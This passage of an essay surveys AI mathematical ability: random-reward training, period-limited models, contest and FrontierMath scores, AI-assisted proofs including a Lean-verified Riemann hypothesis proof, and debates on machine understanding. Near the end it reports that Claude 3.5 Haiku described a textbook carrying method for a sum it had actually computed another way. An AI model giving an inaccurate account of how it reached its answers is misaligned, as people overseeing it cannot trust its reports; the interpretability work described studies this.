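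Memorised test problems do not fully explain the gains either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training an early version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on "questions" made of random tokens. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, provided that each prompt also included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Such practice could not have taught the model mathematics, so it probably learned to use, in the required form, what it had already read. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the competing explanations and describes the question as open.

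These results weaken some of the evidence for self-grading. The largest gain that Zuo and colleagues highlight came from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority votes on AIME 2024. Given 80% of each problem in that test, the same model reproduces the rest 57% of the time. When Shao and colleagues tried the voting method on other model families, it often brought no gain. A gain from self-training is more convincing if it appears in several model families and on problems newer than the models, and if it exceeds the gain from random rewards.

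### Models that have read less

The cleanest way to separate the effects of reading and practice would be to train a model only on texts from before 1913, let it practise, and test it on later mathematics, such as Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931. If the model proved them, it could not have got the proof from anything it had read.

Models trained on such limited text exist. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several, including Ranke-4B, which has versions trained on texts up to different dates between 1913 and 1946, and TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913. Historians and social scientists want them as a source of period language without modern knowledge. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes testing TypewriterLM on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 to see whether later knowledge had leaked in. The test measured memory rather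 than mathematical ability. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) calls it an open question whether models like these can match the reasoning of modern ones.

There seems to be no decisive experiment of this kind yet, and it would be hard to run. TypewriterLM's entire training text is less than half the size of DeepSeekMath's mathematical corpus, and only a small part of it can be mathematics. If the model failed, the reason might be too little training text. Modern material could also leak in, since a modern edition of an old textbook may include a new introduction or notes.

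A model that practised with the verifier would also learn later ideas from it, because Lean's language and Mathlib's definitions draw on a century of mathematics after 1913. Arithmetic problems with numerical answers would avoid this, but they would test much less. For now the closest substitute is Zhang and colleagues' experiment with computer-generated word problems. They knew everything the model had read, but all the mathematics was school arithmetic.

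## What current systems have achieved in mathematics

The systems that made news for their mathematics in 2025 and 2026 are far larger than the models in the word-problem experiment. Their developers disclose little about what the systems read or how they practised. The results show what reading and practice can do together, but rarely how much each contributed.

### Contests and benchmarks

People had to translate the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean for AlphaProof, which then took days to solve the ones it could. At the July 2025 olympiad, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini and an unreleased OpenAI model both worked in ordinary prose and within the contestants' time limit. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The olympiad's own graders marked Gemini's solutions. Three former medallists marked the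 OpenAI model's solutions for the company, which then reported the score itself.

FrontierMath is a harder set of problems, run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Mathematicians wrote its top level, Tier 4, to resemble research, but each problem has a definite answer that a program can check. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected many faulty problems in between and reduced the set from 50 to 43, but the corrections could not plausibly explain so large a rise. Both scores are based only on final answers, not on the reasoning behind them.

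The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of questions that, unlike even very hard exam questions, nobody had answered. Epoch gave several models a fixed budget to work on 68 that were still open, and the best model solved 2, or about 3%. Most announcements of solved problems leave out how many other problems the system failed on, so readers can't calculate a success rate from them.

The budget matters too. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, relaying a BBC report, cites estimates that AI companies have spent tens of millions of dollars on computing to try to solve the most famous problems. At the other extreme, Liam Price, whom Delo's *Že med študijem je sanjal, da bo nekoč dokazal Riemannovo hipotezo* presents as a typical amateur user, obtained a solution to one of Erdős's problems from ChatGPT with a single prompt in April 2026. Erdős's problems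 vary greatly in difficulty, and some stayed open mainly because few people had tried them.

### Two counterexamples

In one of his best-known questions, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 by 10 grid with unit spacing has 100 points and 180 such pairs. Some other arrangements of 100 points have more, but Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an AI system disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with more such pairs than it allows.

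The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed as a question in 1939, was settled in July. It says that a map built from polynomials has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. The determinant, computed from the map's derivatives, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks small regions. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse sends (u, v) to (u − v², v).

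According to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 model to find a map without an inverse, and announced it on X. A counterexample like this may be very hard to find, but people can easily check it without trusting the model or understanding how it arrived at the formula. A computer algebra program can expand the determinant and confirm that it is constant, and two inputs with the same output show that no inverse exists.

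### The zeros of the zeta function

The next result needs some background on the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It describes how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number t, roughly one whole number in every ln t is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln t for every t up to a million therefore gives an estimate of the number of primes below a million, about 78,630. The true number is 78,498, so the estimate is off by about 130. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to x is never more than

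√x · ln x / 8π

once x is above 2,657. For a million, this is about 550.

The sizes of these errors depend on the Riemann zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all those other zeros have real part 1/2, so they lie on a single vertical line.

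By 2026 mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line. In August Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. From then on Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". The two sessions produced 31 million tokens.

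Claude combined two recent lines of work with Enrico Bombieri's 2000 paper, though it didn't prove the hypothesis. The central step is an inequality about a quadratic form, in which zeros on the line contribute positive directions and zeros off it contribute negative ones. In a simple inequality of the same general type, if a list of positive and negative numbers has a positive sum S, and their squares add up to Q, then at least S²/Q of the numbers are positive. So if ten numbers add up to 6 and their squares add up to 9, at least four must be positive. Claude's argument similarly uses overall totals to bound the number of zeros on the line without locating any of them.

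The resulting paper, Claude (2026), names the model as its only author and credits it with both the argument and the verification. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the proof and took responsibility for communicating it. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined it at short notice. Claude also worked with another Anthropic employee to write a Lean version, which passed comparator, as the Fermat proof later did. Claude had searched 54 papers to check that nobody had already published the result. Anthropic didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

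### A disputed result about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. A much simpler equation shows how this could happen. If a quantity y starts at 1 and grows at the rate y², then at time t it equals 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. The official description of the prize problem also accepts a blow-up in the "forced" version, where a smooth outside force pushes the fluid.

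In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had found such a blow-up. On the same day Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, who was working in a personal capacity, posted their own results on related equations. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that OpenAI had written out its results completely in Lean. Buckmaster said that he and Alpöge had Lean proofs of their three published results and were holding back a fourth until Lean finished checking it. Their work built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started.

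Some of the dispute concerns credit. Globes reports claims that OpenAI had relied on earlier researchers' work more than it acknowledged. Buckmaster also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Credit also matters for judging the system's ability, because finding a promising approach by itself is harder for a model than completing one that other people found, even if the final proofs are identical.

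UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, also relaying the BBC, reports that by December people had not verified the proof with the same confidence as the later proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model. 72news.ru's *Ученые подтвердили доказательство нейросетью Claude гипотезы Римана* (2026) reports more than 300 proofs, which the model produced under human supervision. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. CzechCrunch reports that reviewers had recently found defects in some of OpenAI's Lean proofs, such as mismatched statements or non-standard assumptions. The size of the release is therefore a poor guide to how many correct new theorems it contains.

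### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In October 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao still did not expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before 2050, according to *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* in The New Indian Express. On 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website. "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof," he wrote. The note linked to a proof in Lean but not to a paper.

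His claim went beyond the original hypothesis to the Dirichlet L-functions, which resemble the zeta function but give some terms different weights. One of them is 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, which helps to compare the primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 with those that leave remainder 3. The Lean files prove that the zeros of these functions that matter for the primes also lie on the line. Mathematicians call this the generalised Riemann hypothesis, although *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) points out that the proof doesn't cover some wider classes of function.

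The work took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, and used an internal version of Claude. Alpöge chose the direction. He started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method bounds the number of solutions of an equation by constructing a nonzero polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A nonzero polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting a tenfold zero as ten. If such a polynomial has a tenfold zero at each solution, there can be at most ten solutions.

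The method uses derivatives to detect repeated zeros, and whole numbers don't have derivatives in that sense. Alpöge found a substitute in a chain of "theta lifts", which turn one highly symmetric function into another. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with suggesting that the chain should have length √X, where X is roughly the number up to which the argument counts primes. A count up to a million would therefore need a thousand lifts.

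Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has set out the main argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarises one of its central ideas, which is to construct objects that are highly divisible yet limited in size. Whole numbers show why these two properties conflict. A whole number divisible by 2²⁰ is either zero or at least 1,048,576 in size, so proving that it is smaller than this proves that it is zero.

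Alpöge, a number theorist with a doctorate from Princeton, wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He said he had little mastery of some of the theory the proof depends on. For those parts he paraphrased Claude's summary and warned that his description "might make zero sense". He therefore could not vouch for the whole argument himself, and asked readers to rely on the Lean code.

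### Checking 17 million lines

The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Anthropic had joined the Nasdaq the day before the announcement, so it had an obvious interest in good news. Alpöge denied that this explained the timing. Either way, the outside checks matter more than anything he or Anthropic said about the proof.

As with Fermat's Last Theorem, only the final statement and the definitions behind it have to be faithful, and here people had written them beforehand. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they added the theory of these functions to Mathlib, including a formal statement of the hypothesis:

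```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes s = 1 because the sum has no finite value there, but Lean requires every function to have some value everywhere. A specialist can compare these few lines with the textbook definition in minutes, provided Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly.

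On 21 November Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, an organisation that supports Lean's mathematical library, issued a joint statement expressing "full confidence" that the proof was correct. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that dozens of people had already compiled the code without errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the most detailed log of checks, which found that the five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out the files having assumed the hypothesis. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) adds that he also used the result to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which would probably have exposed a mistake in the formal statement.

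A fault in Lean itself could still have made it accept an invalid proof, so the checkers also checked the proof with other programs. One called nanoda, written in a different programming language, accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes, and another called con-leche did so in just over three. A third, lean4lean, stopped on five of the 175,187 files because they exceeded its step limit, but accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit.

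Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes two further precautions. The checkers ran on an exported copy of the proof that contained no executable code, so nothing hidden in Alpöge's files could interfere with them. The checkers con-leche and con-ron also each come with a formal proof that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. On 22 November, a few slower checks were still running, including a repeat of the full export on Lean's official kernel.

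On the first day, James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 or 99% (New York Times, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*). His remaining worry was whether the Lean code proved the right statement. Later checks have addressed that worry fairly thoroughly, and it is now hard to think of a realistic mistake that would have escaped all of them.

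### From code to an explanation

*Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version reached 60,000 pages. That is far more than anyone could referee. Alpöge suspected that most of it was unnecessary, and his note said it was too poor to publish. The note also gave its length as more than 250,000 pages, but three days later he admitted on X that he had inflated the figure as a joke, and apologised.

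According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, volunteers trying to shorten the code found that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of it. The rest develops established theory that the argument needs, much of it missing from Mathlib. Deleting everything the main theorems never use removed only about 8% of the lines, and the shortened version didn't compile.

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two much shorter versions, and Claude had written all the code. Sernau expanded the definitions until the proof became one long, flat argument, simplified that, and then folded it back into separate pieces. This can expose waste that nobody would notice reading one file at a time, such as a fact proved for every dimension when the only later step that uses it needs dimension two. Some parts also needed completely new arguments. The original took 21 hours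 to compile on a powerful server, while the new code takes one or two hours on a good desktop.

| Text | Length | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof | 17.4 million lines | Accepted by several independent checkers |
| Readable Lean version | about 300,000 lines | Accepted by several independent checkers |
| Compact Lean version | about 76,000 lines | Accepted by several independent checkers |
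| Rubinstein's account in prose | 265 pages | Some intermediate results still without a readable proof |
| Bartosz Naskręcki's account in prose | 1,155 pages | No full independent review |
| Account by the rh-lean-roadmap project | 1,687 pages | No full independent review |

AI models helped to write all three prose accounts. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that Rubinstein used Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini. Lean's kernel checks only the code, so the prose could easily contain a misleading sentence even though the proof is correct. The faithfulness problem in the formalized textbooks was the reverse, since there the code could misstate the prose.

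The method may also extend to another family of zeta functions, those attached to certain number systems larger than the fractions. The company Axiom Math announced this version on 29 November. Its Lean proof assumes three results from the literature as axioms. Outside checkers confirmed that the code compiles and that it uses exactly those three, but the extension is less secure than the original until someone compares them with the published theorems.

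An incomplete proof by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI and said that the draft was not ready for circulation. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it credible and saw no major gaps, though he had supervised Masullo's doctorate. Masullo's approach is completely different from Alpöge and Claude's. If his proof holds up, it would show that a person working alone could prove the hypothesis, but over a much longer time.

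### The Clay Institute's position

On 22 November the Clay Institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* summarises the institute's prize rules, which require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. By December no journal had published a complete account that people could read. The institute therefore can't award the prize before the end of 2028 unless it changes its rules.

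The institute also has to decide whether Alpöge is eligible. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era" (IBTimes Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The institute's caution isn't evidence of a flaw in the proof, and Bridson called the announcement one of "historic significance".

### How much of this was self-teaching?

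These research results avoid the problem of memorised benchmark answers, because a model can't have memorised the solution to an open problem unless somebody had published it somewhere obscure. It could still have read most of the ideas that the solution uses. Claude combined other people's papers to get its bound on the zeros, and most of the code for the Riemann hypothesis develops theory that number theorists already had. In both cases the system used what it had read to reach a theorem that did not appear in anything it had read.

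It is much harder to say what practice added. The developers trained these models with rewards as well as on text, but did not publish a comparison of how the same model did on any of these problems before and after practice, so the results cannot settle the argument about whether practice adds ability or makes existing ability more reliable. A small gain in reliability could have been decisive in a proof as long as the Riemann one.

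Claude also did something like practice during its work on the zeta zeros. It tried hundreds of ideas, tested them on known zeros, had copies of itself look for errors, and used the ideas that passed. Anthropic's account doesn't mention training between the first and second attempts, so Claude probably kept what it learned in its notes and prompts rather than its weights.

The amount of human guidance varied widely. Price sent one prompt, and Sumner offered encouragement but no mathematics. Alpöge had prepared for years and chose the starting point for the whole argument, an analogy with Stepanov's proof. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared him to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Nobody has reported giving the same version of Claude the same problem without Alpöge, so how far it would have got is unknown.

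People also chose nearly all the problems. The partial exception is the result on the zeta zeros. Sumner asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude recognised that a different theorem, a bound that emerged from a failed attempt, was worth proving and writing up. Systems that set their own exercises have rarely shown that kind of judgement. Claude may have learned it from the many papers in which mathematicians treat that bound as a goal.

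## Whether the ability amounts to understanding

A system that has proved the Riemann hypothesis can certainly do mathematics. People disagree about whether it understands mathematics, partly because they mean different things by "understand". A small theorem helps to distinguish these meanings.

The number 5 is a sum of two squares, 2² + 1², and so is 13, which is 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is another, 4² + 7². Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives two proofs that this always happens. To check the first, one only has to multiply out

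(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

The second uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i² = −1. Multiplying such a number by its mirror image, a − bi, gives a² + b², called its norm. The mirror image of a product is the product of the mirror images, so the norm of a product is the product of the norms, which is what the theorem states.

A proof assistant would accept either proof, but the second also helps a reader prove related results. For example, the product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b² also has that form. A reader who knows only the first formula has to find a new one to prove this, while a reader who understands the second proof can replace i with the square root of −2 and use the same argument. The numbers 3 and 11 have this form, and so does their product, 33 = 1² + 2 × 4².

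### What would count as evidence

Avigad argues that understanding consists of abilities like this one. When asked what it means for a student to understand groups, a teacher will list things the student can do, such as recognising examples and applying the theorems. On this account, it doesn't matter whether the abilities belong to a student, a neural network or a community of mathematicians. The evidence for understanding is performance across a range of cases. The working definition applied earlier to ALEX, the program that learned algebra from one chapter, is of the same kind.

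The abilities have to go beyond checking proofs. Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré's observation that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in a particular order, as well as whether each is correct. In *Understanding in mathematics* (2024), Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris develop this into a theory that understanding a proof means reconstructing the plan behind it. Silver's program LP did a crude version of this in the 1980s by recording the purpose of each step in a worked example.

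In a 1994 essay, the geometer William Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and he judged their work by whether it helped people think more clearly. When a computer helped prove in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, few people doubted the theorem, but many were dissatisfied because they wanted to understand the proof. By Thurston's standard, the evidence that a proof has helped is what people can do and tell one another afterwards, so a machine could understand a proof perfectly and still add little if nobody learned from it.

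John Searle's 1980 objection applies even to a system with every ability on Avigad's list. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes back other shapes, which are excellent answers. He understands neither the questions nor the answers, and Searle argued that a computer is in the same position, because it too handles symbols only by their form. Searle accepted that a machine could think, since he regarded the brain as a machine, but denied that running a program could ever be enough for thinking.

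One reply is that the man is only a component, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and walk out of the room, and that he would then contain the whole system and still know no Chinese. His critics say this doesn't show that the system lacks understanding, because the man could be carrying out a process that understands Chinese without understanding it himself.

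Other critics distrust the intuition because the story hides how much work the man would have to do. A language model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions for each token. At one operation per second, the man would need about 500 years to produce one token. It is hard to have a reliable intuition about what such a process understands.

A third reply is that a machine could understand its symbols if cameras and mechanical arms connected them to the world. Searle thought this would only supply more symbols. The dispute matters less in mathematics than in ordinary conversation, because people don't learn what a prime number is by looking at one, and most of what there is to know about 7 concerns its relations to other numbers, which symbols can express. So if manipulating symbols is ever enough for understanding, it is most likely to be enough in mathematics.

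Searle assumed that the answers were perfect, so no test score can count for or against his argument. Tests can show which abilities a system has, and on Avigad's account that is enough to make progress.

### Altered problems

A system that has memorised a method without understanding it should do worse when a problem changes. In 2024 researchers at Apple tested this with GSM-Symbolic, which contains 50 versions of each of 100 school word problems from GSM8K, with different names and numbers. The 25 models tended to do worse on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that the models did not really reason.

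Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. Their analysis accounted for the fact that fifty versions of one problem share its difficulty and so carry much less information than fifty separate problems. The new versions also generally contained larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder without changing the reasoning. For 5 of the 8 models, the effect stopped being significant whenever they reworded the worked examples in the prompt. With only 100 original problems, a real decline could easily fail to reach significance, so the models may still have had some weakness, but the evidence doesn't support a conclusion about language models in general.

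All those models are old, but superficial changes can still cause newer ones to make mistakes. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added typing errors to 100 GSM8K problems. GPT-5.4 solved 97% of the problems without errors, 93% with errors that imitated keyboard slips, and 82% with another kind of typing error. This tests careful reading more than mathematics, since a misspelt word doesn't change the problem.

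For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctoral students changed the mathematics in 279 of the hardest MATH problems while altering as little of the text as they could. (This is a different Huang from the one behind R-Zero.) The students wrote a simple and a hard version of each problem. The method for the original problem still works on the simple version but not on the hard one.

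| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The two strongest models scored almost as well on the simple versions as on the original problems, so they had not merely memorised the answers. They scored about 15 points lower on the hard versions. That drop alone is weak evidence that they lack understanding, because the hard versions are harder than the originals, and a student who understood the originals would lose marks on them too.

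The mistakes are more informative. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random to give presentations. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in a row. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three in a row, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the first presenter must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore sit in the middle, which happens in a third of the cases where the three sit in a row, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes noted the new condition but reduced it to "all three sit together" and answered 1/12. It was right in half of its 20 attempts, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

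Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by hand and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to a remembered method. Showing a model the original problem and its solution could make it do worse on the hard version. ALEX made a similar mistake when it divided one term instead of the whole side of an equation, because that step had worked in earlier cases.

There seem to be no published scores on these problems for the models of 2026, which probably make far fewer such mistakes on school mathematics. *Objects Without Morphisms* (2026) finds a similar fault at a higher level, in how a model handles a theorem's hypotheses when it restates a result. Hypotheses are the conditions a theorem needs, like "nonzero" in "every nonzero number has a reciprocal". In 37 cases the restatement had to spell out a hypothesis to stay as strong as the original. The model did so in 8 of them with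 a plain prompt, and in 33 when the prompt asked for every hypothesis that was needed. But with the second prompt it also kept the hypothesis in 25 of another 37 cases, where the restatement should have absorbed it. The instruction made the model list more conditions without making it much better at telling which ones the statement required. The experiment is small, and its authors call part of it provisional.

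*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) finds related errors in attempts at First Proof, a set of questions that working mathematicians took from their research. One problem involved smoothing a surface with corners. The model's attempt correctly showed that the surface could be smoothed near each corner, but included no check that the separate repairs agreed where they overlapped. Another attempt presented a false claim as though it were common knowledge, and the reasoning from that claim was correct. Each line of such a proof can look fine, and only somebody who knows what the whole argument has to prove will see the gap.

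Models have become better at catching someone else's errors. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports that when models had to continue from reasoning that contained a planted mathematical mistake, their accuracy fell by 18% on average. Small models lost the most, while GPT-5.2 lost only 7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost nothing. Noticing errors is part of the working definition of understanding, and the better models do this well, at least with short problems.

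### Defining a concept and using it

Teachers often assume that a student who can define a concept clearly has understood it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why they are usually right. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out every common misunderstanding. For example, a person who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in both the definition and the examples. Exams rely on people's misunderstandings being limited in this way, so they may not work for a machine that misunderstands in ways no person would.

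The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models then had to classify examples, write their own and edit existing ones. Of the three fields, game theory is the closest to mathematics. Its concepts included the strictly dominant strategy, which does better than every alternative whatever the other players do.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They also got about 28% of the yes-or-no classification questions wrong, which Mancoridis and colleagues report as a failure rate of 55%. Guessing gets half of these questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 100% mean "no better than guessing". A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, argues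 that the doubling inflates the results and makes the tables confusing.

The post also objects that people show such a gap between definition and use, and good evidence supports this. Some of the children in Resnick's interviews explained borrowing much as a teacher would and then subtracted wrongly. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, but they did not give people the same tasks for comparison. So their results show that a good definition is weak evidence of understanding in these models, but not how much weaker it is than in a student.

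The researchers also tested whether the models were at least self-consistent. In one test, a model wrote an example or non-example of a concept and later had to identify which it was. In another, it wrote questions related to one it had already answered correctly, answered them, and then graded its own answers, including some it had been told to make slightly wrong. The table gives error rates without the doubling.

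| Model | Misjudged its own examples | Misjudged its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 2% | 33% |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering, hardly ever contradicted their own examples, but they did worse in the grading test than some models that don't reason this way. The LessWrong post describes the first measure as more interesting and raises the question of whether it improves with larger models and more reasoning. The table suggests that it does, but nobody seems to have repeated the study on 2026 models.

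### How a network adds

Researchers can't always tell from a network's behaviour whether it uses a general method or a large collection of tricks, so they have looked inside networks. They have mostly studied addition, because it is simple enough to follow.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and others worked out how a small neural network did addition modulo 113, in which numbers start again from 0 after 112. The network had trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the rest, but much later in training it got nearly all the others right too.

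The network treats each number as a position on a circle. A twelve-hour clock shows the idea with smaller numbers. To add 9 and 7, turn each hour into an angle, at 30° per hour, which gives 270° and 210°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle. These are 0 and −1 for the 9, and −0.866 and −0.5 for the 7. It then combines them by a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y = 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5

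The matching rule for sines gives 0.866. The angle with this cosine and sine is 120°, or 4 o'clock, which is the right answer. To choose it, the network scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The score is 1 for 4 o'clock and 0.866 for its neighbours, 3 and 5.

That is a narrow margin, and on a circle of 113 numbers it would be only about 0.0015. The network widens it by using several circles, each with a different size of step between numbers. Suppose the clock example has a second circle on which each hour is a 150° step. The neighbours of 4 o'clock score −0.866 on that circle, so their total is 0. The right answer totals 2 and the best wrong answer only 1. The real network relied mainly on five such circles. It could still add after Nanda's group removed everything else, but not after they removed the circles.

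Nobody had programmed any trigonometry into the network. It had learned a method that works for every pair of numbers because of a mathematical identity, much as the proof with norms works for every pair of sums of squares. But the network can add only modulo 113, and it can't explain what it does or notice a mistake, so it has just one of the many abilities that make up an understanding of addition.

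Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found something similar in 2025 in three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The models represent whole numbers below 100 along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. A number's position along the spring shows roughly how large it is, and its position around the coil shows where it falls in repeating cycles, including one of length 10, which gives the last digit. To add two numbers, the models appear to combine their positions by the clock method, although the researchers could not identify every step. The waves therefore also occur in models that learned from ordinary text, not only in one tiny network.

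Also in 2025, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of components estimates that the sum is somewhere in the low nineties. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The only number near the estimate that ends in 5 is 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead described the method taught in school, claiming to have added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

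Claude explained its answer with a correct method for addition, but it had used a different method. It had probably learned to explain sums from people's explanations, and learned to do them separately, by predicting answers. The adults in the game VanLehn described showed the same mismatch. A model's explanation is therefore good evidence that it can explain, but poor evidence of how it reached an answer without written working.

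Other researchers have emphasised the tricks that models use. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and others found that much of the arithmetic in several language models depended on neurons with very simple roles. One neuron might respond when the result falls in a certain range, and another when a number has a certain last digit. No single neuron does the addition, but enough of them together usually produce the right answer. Nikankin's group called this a "bag of heuristics".

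The two pictures conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds to results ending in 5 could be one piece of the circle that tracks last digits, even if it looks like a trick on its own. Anthropic found that the component for numbers ending in 6 and 9 also became active when the model worked out the year a journal volume appeared, so the lookup is at least reusable. Where the method stops working matters more for understanding. Minerva added ten-digit numbers fairly well and eighteen-digit numbers badly, whereas somebody who knows why carrying works can add numbers of any length, given enough paper.

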